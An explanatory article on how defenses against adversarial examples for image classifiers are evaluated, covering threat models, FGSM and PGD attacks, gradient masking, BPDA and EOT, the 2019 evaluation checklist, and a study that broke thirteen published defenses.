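# Standardized and adaptive evaluation of defenses against adversarial attacks

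## What a robustness score measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier, a network that names the animal in a picture. The network labels one photograph "panda" but gives a different name to a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this effect in deep neural networks and found that an alteration computed for one network could also fool another trained on different data.

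A defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers have published many defenses, usually with a score giving the share of test images that the model still classified correctly under attack. Other researchers then broke most of these defenses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing and provides a checklist of common errors. Other researchers later built AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks to run against every defense, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it.

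### A small change to one image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked GoogLeNet, a classifier for photographs. For each pixel value they computed whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the network's loss, the number that measures how wrong its output is. They then moved every value by the same amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

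x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value. GoogLeNet's classification changed with ε at 0.007, which matched the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image. The procedure is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that small changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels. Take a model that multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and sums the results. An attacker can raise the sum by εmn by increasing each value by ε where its weight is positive and decreasing it by ε where its weight is negative. The increase in the sum grows with the number of pixels, although no value changes by more than ε. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small color pictures in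 ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, so n is 3,072.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. If all the weights have the same size, random pushes typically shift the sum by about εm√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times smaller than the shift from the deliberate push. This is one reason random testing can't replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues give another, which applies to any system. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. An attacker searches for such an input, but a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding one, and will almost always conclude that the system never fails.

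### The threat model

To interpret a robustness score, a reader needs to know what the attacker was allowed to do. The threat model specifies this. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and regard it as part of the defense. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. It is trivial if the attacker has no limits, because they can replace the original image with a picture of something else.

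An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing a defense normally test it against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those resists targeted attacks too. Some applications need a narrower goal. For example, the maker of a malware detector may worry only about malicious programs being classified as harmless.

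A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can see only its outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries.

For images, most threat models limit the attacker's capabilities by setting a perturbation budget, ε, on the distance between the original and the altered image. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10.

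An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which the software divides by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 budget is shared across all the values. A budget of 0.5 is enough to change a single value by 127 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each.

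The budget must be too small to change what the picture shows. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, faulted the DEEPSEC testing platform for using ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5 and more. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier could do better than guess.

Budgets of this kind cover only a narrow range of attacks. A real attacker might instead rotate the picture or shift its colors. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A low score is therefore evidence of weakness outside the threat model as well, but a high score does not show that the model is robust there.

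People who attack a defense must also stay within its threat model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Their attack ran in several stages, and a bug measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the final changes were up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, who co-developed the defense, found the error. The original result did not show that the defense was broken, because changes that large were outside its threat model, but the corrected attack still broke it.

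### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and δ is the change to the image. Because the score takes the minimum over all allowed δ, an image counts as wrong if even one of them causes an error. The change can be zero, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

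Nobody can compute this number by checking every possible image. Each value in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move up to 8 levels up or down, which gives it up to 17 settings and makes about 10^3780 possible images around one photograph. Croce and colleagues also point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method solves all such problems in a practical amount of time.

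Evaluators run an attack instead, which is a search for one harmful δ. If the search succeeds, the matter is settled for that image. If it fails, there may be no harmful change, or there may be one that the search missed, and the evaluator counts the image as a survivor in both cases. The measured score can then be too high but never too low, provided the attack kept to the budget. It is an upper bound. A mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the label works from the other side. Every image with a proof is certainly robust, and an image without one may be robust too, so the proven share is a lower bound:

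proven share ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes attacks as surrogates for the true worst case, and a weak surrogate makes the model look more robust than it is. The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for it. In April 2026, the second-ranked CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack. The top-ranked model had 73.71% on both measures and a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

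### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
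3. Move each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check the label.

The random start might move the red value of 120 in the earlier example to 125. If the gradient is positive and the step is 2 levels, the first step takes the value to 127 and the second to 129. That is outside the budget, so the projection sets it back to 128. The other 3,071 values move too, and the gradient changes with them, which is why several small steps find more adversarial examples than the single large step of FGSM.

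Mądry and colleagues ran a range of attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8 levels. The network was the same throughout.

| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy with the same defense | 64.2% |
| FGSM, 1 step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
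| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

All five attack scores are valid upper bounds on this network's robust accuracy, but only the lowest is very informative. Anyone who stopped at the second row would have reported a nearly perfect defense.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around some images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

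### Gradient masking and adversarial training

PGD needs gradients that point toward adversarial examples. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to a coarse scale before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, because a slightly larger change moves the pixel to the next rounded value. Making gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking.

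Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which a defense's design can mask gradients. Operations such as rounding can make the gradient nonexistent or wrong, randomness in the model can change it on every run, and a very long chain of computation can make it vanishingly small or extremely large. Attackers can work around each of these. Against rounding, for example, the attacker runs the defense normally but computes the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, which gives a useful approximation. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one in part.

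Standard attacks can still overstate a defense's robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the outputs of several layers with an elaborate ranking rule. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the ranking rule with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on this simplified model and fed them to the real one, and accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images and vary by about two points between runs, far too little to explain the drop.

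Adversarial training, the main defense that does not depend on masking, consists of training a model on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the images that the attack produced. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step FGSM for the inner part and cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples adapted to those examples alone and had no resistance to PGD. They used PGD for the inner part instead, which produced the network in the table above. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%,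 compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in this defense, and their attacks left it with 47% accuracy, consistent with the published claim. They warned that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured by other distances. According to Zhang and colleagues, every other kind of defense supported only by experiments has eventually been broken.

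### Counting over several attacks

Any one attack can miss errors that another would find, so evaluators run several and combine the results. Suppose a model classifies ten unaltered images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify altered versions of images 1 to 4, and attack B does the same for images 4 to 7. Under either attack alone, the model still classifies six of the ten images correctly, or 60%. Together the attacks cause errors on seven images, counting image 4 once, so the combined score is 30%.

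The figure to report is 30%, because an attacker can try both attacks on every image and needs only one to work. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst attack for each image and then averaging over the images. Averaging for each attack first and then picking the worst attack gives 60% here. They add that the gap is often small in practice, because one strong attack tends to break most of the images that the others break. The gap widens when the attacks fail on different images, so an evaluator gains little from running near-duplicates. AutoAttack counts the same way and runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

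Carlini found that DEEPSEC had averaged over both attacks and distance metrics. He wrote that the resulting number would be correct for an attacker who picks a distance metric at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time), then picks a random attack for that metric and accepts whatever result it gives.

### What the attacker knows

Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 work on ciphers, and cryptography still follows it by making the algorithm public and keeping only the key secret. Designs leak, or outsiders work them out. Adversarial examples also carry over between neural networks, so an attacker without access to a network can train a substitute and attack that instead. In the table above, adversarial examples built on a substitute without the defense lowered the target's accuracy by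 barely a point, while those built on a substitute with the same defense lowered it by 23 points. A defender who tests only with the first kind of substitute is measuring robustness to attackers who don't know about the defense, and can't control how long attackers will remain unaware of it.

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or tunes against a particular defense, knowing how it works. A static attack set is a fixed collection of altered inputs that an evaluator reuses unchanged against every defense. DEEPSEC used a static set, which its developers computed on undefended models. Carlini and colleagues regard surviving attacks that ignore the defense as a bare minimum, which gives no reason to expect the defense to hold against later attacks.

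Carlini and colleagues still allow a defender to keep some things secret, under two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

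## The 2019 checklist for testing defenses

Many items on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues come from two rounds of attacks on published work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye and colleagues attacked the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018.

### Ten detectors

A detector is meant to recognize altered images so that the system can refuse to classify them, not to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their developers had believed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector and simply used a stronger attack. An attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple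 datasets.

Weak test attacks explain part of this. Metzen and colleagues built a detector that reads the classifier's inner layers, and it caught 99% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Carlini and Wagner used a slower attack with many steps. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of those examples but also flagged 28% of unaltered images. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, the detector stopped working altogether.

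Another detector worked only because of a quirk in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Attacks usually change those pixels slightly, so the detector was in effect checking the border. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and unaltered images.

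The strongest of the ten detectors runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and flags any image on which the outputs disagree. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the disagreement score into one function and searched for images that would fool both. The detector still caught 60% of these images, because the combined function was badly scaled for gradient descent. They then searched for changes that fooled several fixed copies of the randomized network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have seemed fairly effective.

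### Two repairs for useless gradients

Athalye and colleagues used two main techniques to get around the masked gradients in the ICLR defenses, and the checklist recommends both.

The first is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get an output, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying together the slopes of all the layers on the way. One layer with a slope of zero therefore wipes out the whole gradient. BPDA leaves the forward pass as it is, but on the backward pass it replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Suppose the defense is a cleaning step g placed before the classifier f. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

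∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that making the replacement on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well, or not at all.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds six of the thresholds. Like rounding, this encoding has no useful slope. Buckman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 pixel levels. Athalye and colleagues substituted a function in which each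 digit rises gradually, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Buckman and colleagues had trained the model against their own weaker attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

The other technique, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it to fool classifiers with physical objects, which a camera may see from any angle and in any light. They printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that a classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only 2. To find the pattern, they averaged over many random views:

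∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a change of viewpoint, and E is the average over all possible transformations. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it by drawing a few transformations at each step and averaging their gradients.

The same method works when the defense supplies the randomness. Xie and colleagues resized each photograph to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of these patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

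### The three tiers

The checklist, dated February 18, 2019, sorts its advice by how much damage a mistake can do.

| Tier | Effect of a mistake | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | Can invalidate the whole claim | A precise threat model; adaptive attacks on the full defense; released code and models; clean accuracy; basic sanity tests; results over a range of budgets; all attack settings |
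| Common pitfalls | Can hide a weakness, though some items do not apply to every defense | Varied attacks; gradient-free and transfer attacks; averaging over randomness; BPDA where layers lack gradients; enough steps; comparison with earlier work |
| Special cases | Matters in fewer evaluations | Proofs where possible; random noise; targeted and untargeted attacks; tests with parts of the defense removed; trials of new attacks on defenses known to be broken |

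*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), a forerunner of the checklist, uses a simple cipher to show why the threat model should grant the attacker full knowledge of the defense. The cipher shifts every letter by 13 places, so anyone can break it by shifting the letters back. Changing the shift to 14 defeats the old attack but makes the cipher no more secure. A defense that has only survived existing attacks may rely on a similar change.

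Attacks also need access to the whole defense from input to output. This requirement rules out evaluations that attack the classifier but skip any processing before it. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and thought that an attack through the cleaning step was impractical. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%.

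The requirement to report clean accuracy exposes defenses that gain robustness by failing on ordinary inputs. A detector can stop every attack by rejecting every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to plot how many attacks their detector catches against how many harmless images it rejects.

### Checks on the attack itself

Several items on the checklist compare two attacks, one of which has all the other's options and more. The attack with more options should do at least as well. If it does worse, its search has gone wrong and the reported accuracy is too high.

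More steps are one such advantage. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often. If it does, the original attack stopped too early. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found this problem in a defense that trains a model to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version. Kannan and colleagues, who developed the defense, had claimed 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at a budget of 16/255. Their evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default. Accuracy fell sharply at 100 steps, and a new implementation that ran for up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6%.

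The effect can also be smaller. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under PGD was 49.7% after 20 steps, 45.3% after 40, 42.4% after 100, 41.6% after 400 and 40.9% after 1,000. The 20-step test overstated the model's robustness by almost nine points, but accuracy had nearly leveled off by 400 steps.

A level curve can still mislead, because a stuck search also stops improving. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that logit squeezing and a form of logit pairing made adversarial examples harder to find using gradients without making the models robust. It recommends restarting PGD from many random points and searching systematically over the attack's settings.

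A larger perturbation budget should also help the attacker, since every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. At a very large budget, accuracy should fall to that of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, and with no limit the attack should always succeed. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The Defense-GAN paper reports an attack with no limit on MNIST that fooled its strongest model less than 5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were broken. Their own attack, which had a limit, succeeded 45% of the time, making Defense-GAN the one ICLR defense that they broke only partially.

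Gradient-free attacks provide another comparison. One of them, SPSA, chooses a random direction that raises some pixel values and lowers the others. It measures the loss a short distance forward and back along that direction, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. Averaging these estimates over many directions can give a usable gradient even where the true gradient is zero, because the loss is measured at points some distance apart. The estimate is less accurate than a working gradient, so SPSA should normally do worse than PGD. If it does better, the defense is probably masking its gradients. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* reports that gradient-free attacks brought several published defenses close to zero accuracy.

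When a model's gradients are useful to an attacker, PGD, which uses them directly, should lower accuracy more than SPSA, which estimates them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports this pattern for one model, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. SPSA rarely did better than PGD on any single image.

Adversarial examples made on a different model should be weaker still, since the attacker does not use the target at all. But in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding, these examples left 67% accuracy while the white-box attack left 80%, a warning that the white-box attack was too weak.

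### An invented example

Suppose the developers of a CIFAR-10 defense claim 71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and publish this table. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| Random noise, 10,000 tries per image | 8/255 | 84% |
| FGSM, 1 step | 8/255 | 66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 71% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 63% |
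| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 74% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 38% |
| SPSA, gradient-free | 8/255 | 52% |

The claim rests on PGD with 100 steps, and five other rows count against it:

- FGSM takes a single step and still does more damage than PGD with 100, so PGD is probably getting stuck.
- Doubling the steps to 200 lowers accuracy by eight points, so the attack had not finished.
- Accuracy rises from 71% to 74% when the budget doubles. The attacker has gained options and lost successes, which can only be a failure of the search.
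- At 128/255 the attacker can turn every image gray, so a working attack would leave 10% at most. This one leaves 38%.
- SPSA does 19 points more damage than PGD without using the gradient, which points to gradient masking.

The random noise result is as expected, because noise should do worse than PGD. The table shows only that robust accuracy is at most 52%. It may be well below that, since the other attacks may have succeeded on images where SPSA failed. The next step would be to find out what is making the gradients unreliable and repeat the test with BPDA, EOT or a different loss function.

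### A negative goal

Fixing all five rows would still not show that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the claim is that no attack within the threat model succeeds. No number of failed attacks can prove this, since one untried attack might still succeed. Mistakes in testing are also hard to notice, because a faulty attack produces the same high score as a strong defense, and someone who has just spent months on a defense will be inclined to believe the score. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to try as hard as they can to break the defense once its design is complete.

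*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and predicts that some useless defenses would pass every one. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses known at the time, did not meet them all. Each item was included because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that had already failed, so the list covers the common mistakes of early 2019. The paper predicts that later mistakes will be different. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen defenses, most of which their developers had tested with adaptive attacks.

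Carlini and colleagues open the list by warning that following it mindlessly would probably do more harm than good. For example, randomness in a model makes most gradient-free attacks fail, so a randomized defense can pass the gradient-free check even when its gradients are useless too. An evaluator who runs the check without considering this learns nothing about the defense and may become more confident in it. Other researchers have since developed formal tests of whether an attack is working.

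### Why code and models matter

Attacking a defense cannot prove it robust, so it matters that other researchers can test it too. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. They ask developers to release their code because a short conference paper rarely describes a defense completely. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they tested in 2017, even after asking for it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as testing them. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, still criticize robustness tests for using mismatched models and unverified implementations.

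Developers also need to release the exact models they tested. Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result for adversarial logit pairing but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own figures came from other models, which they had not released. Outsiders therefore could not check the 27.9% claim on those models.

Attackers make mistakes as well. Athalye and colleagues listed stochastic activation pruning among the six defenses they broke completely. This defense switches off neurons at random and averages the output over many runs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that Carlini had left out the averaging when he rebuilt the defense. To restore clean accuracy to about 83%, he had doubled the number of random draws that decide which neurons stay on, which weakened the defense. Against the correct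 version, the original attack failed on most images.

Adversarial examples made on the undefended network worked better than the direct attack, which is one of the checklist's warning signs. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA, keeping the pruning on the forward pass and removing it from the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. They caution that BPDA often makes attacks worse because it uses an incorrect gradient, and that it happened to help here. The defense was indeed broken, but the published evidence had been wrong for more than two years. The error was discovered only because both teams had released their code, although Dhillon and Carlini think the doubled setting should have revealed it from the start.

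## Thirteen defenses broken by attacks designed by hand

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that nearly all developers were testing their defenses with adaptive attacks by 2020, as the checklist recommends, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To check whether the newer defenses were as robust as claimed, they designed attacks by hand against thirteen of them. All thirteen were weaker than the original tests had suggested, most of them much weaker.

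The attacks used only well-known techniques, such as BPDA and EOT, which the defenses' developers had not used well. Many developers had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense and run it unchanged on their own defense. This hardly counts as an adaptive attack, because Athalye and colleagues had asked for one built after the defense was complete. Tramèr and colleagues thought earlier attack papers were partly to blame because they usually described only the attack that finally worked. In their own paper, they also describe their wrong guesses and failed attempts.

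### Choosing the thirteen

Tramèr and colleagues chose only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, which meant that independent reviewers had found them sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so when two worked alike, the team took only one. All the developers claimed white-box robustness and had released their code or supplied it on request.

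Tramèr and colleagues chose individual defenses for different reasons. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed masking a network's gradients on purpose, so its success would have contradicted the view that masking is a basic flaw. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector that relied on what Tramèr and colleagues considered a common misconception, that quirks of standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples. The team chose asymmetrical adversarial training, which they expected to withstand their attacks, because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

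Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all the developers had run adaptive tests, but in their case notes they identify four defenses that lacked a proper adaptive test, so at most nine of the thirteen had one.

### From a first reading to a working attack

For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and then the code, looking for reasons the original tests might have missed something. They tested each hypothesis. In most cases they then wrote a new loss function, chose a method for optimizing it, and revised one or the other after seeing the result.

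One of the thirteen was an ensemble by Pang and colleagues, who trained several networks to give diverse outputs so that the group would be harder to fool. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Nothing in the design seemed to mask gradients, so ordinary PGD should have worked. But at a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored higher than a leading adversarially trained model, 30.4% to 27.8%, which was implausible. The attacks had also run for only ten small steps, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected they had stopped too early.

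Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Attacking each image three times from different random starts reduced it to 7%. A different attack was then used on the images that the model still classified correctly. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moves toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong labels. A few repetitions of this attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

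The table gives the results that Tramèr and colleagues report for all thirteen defenses. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. A dash means that Tramèr and colleagues give no comparable earlier figure.

| Defense | How it works | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Destroys gradients; includes adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
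| The Odds are Odd | Detects attacks by adding noise | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers | Reconstruct the image and label for each class | – | 1% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses MNIST images to undo changes to a few pixels | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Half the attacks need under 15 pixels |
| Rethinking cross-entropy | Trains with a new loss function | 24% | Under 0.5% |
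| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Detects altered speech by transcribing the opening separately | Some attacks failed even with no limit | All succeed, with changes 12% larger than without the defense |
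| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector per class (two versions) | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Detects attacks with two opposed checks (developers' own budget) | – | Under 1% |

Developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed that the results were accurate. The thirteenth team did not reply.

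### Six recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues group what they learned into six themes:

- Attack the whole defense, or something close to it. The developers of the sparse Fourier transform had tested it only on adversarial examples made without the compression step. Every operation in that step has a usable gradient, so an existing attack worked on the full system about as well as on an undefended model.
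- Aim at the parts that matter. The generative classifier combines four scores for each class, and attacks on the combination failed even at very large budgets. Only one of the four differed much between classes. PGD on that score alone left less than 5% accuracy.
- Choose an objective that makes the search easier. The cross-entropy defense assigns each class a fixed point and labels an image by the nearest one. Its class scores were so far apart, with the highest near 0 and the rest near −200, that the usual loss worked poorly. Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the image directly toward another class's point.
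- Use a consistent loss, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.
- Try different search methods and settings. The diverse ensemble fell mainly to longer and larger steps, while other defenses call for attacks that do not rely on the gradient.
- Use a strong attack for adversarial training. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy, while the same training without ME-Net gives over 40%. The attack used in training had not averaged over ME-Net's randomness, so it probably produced weak examples.

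Tramèr and colleagues also advise keeping attacks simple, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. Hu and colleagues built the detector called "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", which accepts an image only if random noise doesn't change its label and an attack can change it within a few steps. Hu and colleagues' own adaptive attack tried to minimize a sum of four terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks.

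### Consistent losses

A defense either fails on an image or doesn't, which gives an attack no gradient to follow, so the attack maximizes a loss function instead. Gradient masking makes the maximum hard to find. If the loss is inconsistent, the defense might correctly handle even the image that maximizes it.

Yin and colleagues, who developed asymmetrical adversarial training, trained a separate detector for each class. One version of their defense gives an image the label of the highest-scoring detector and rejects the image if that score is too low. To attack it, they maximized the highest score among the wrong classes:

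L(x′) = max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′)

Here hᵢ is the detector's score for class i, and y is the correct class. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck (invented numbers). A change to the picture that adds 4 to every score raises the loss from 2 to 6, but the label is still cat because cat leads dog by 9 to 6.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class t and maximized its lead over the rest:

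Lₜ(x′) = hₜ(x′) − max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x′)

With dog as the target, this loss is −3 both before and after the change, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't help the attack. Once the loss is above zero, the model labels the picture "dog". The attack then raises the dog score further so that the defense does not reject the image. The attack repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

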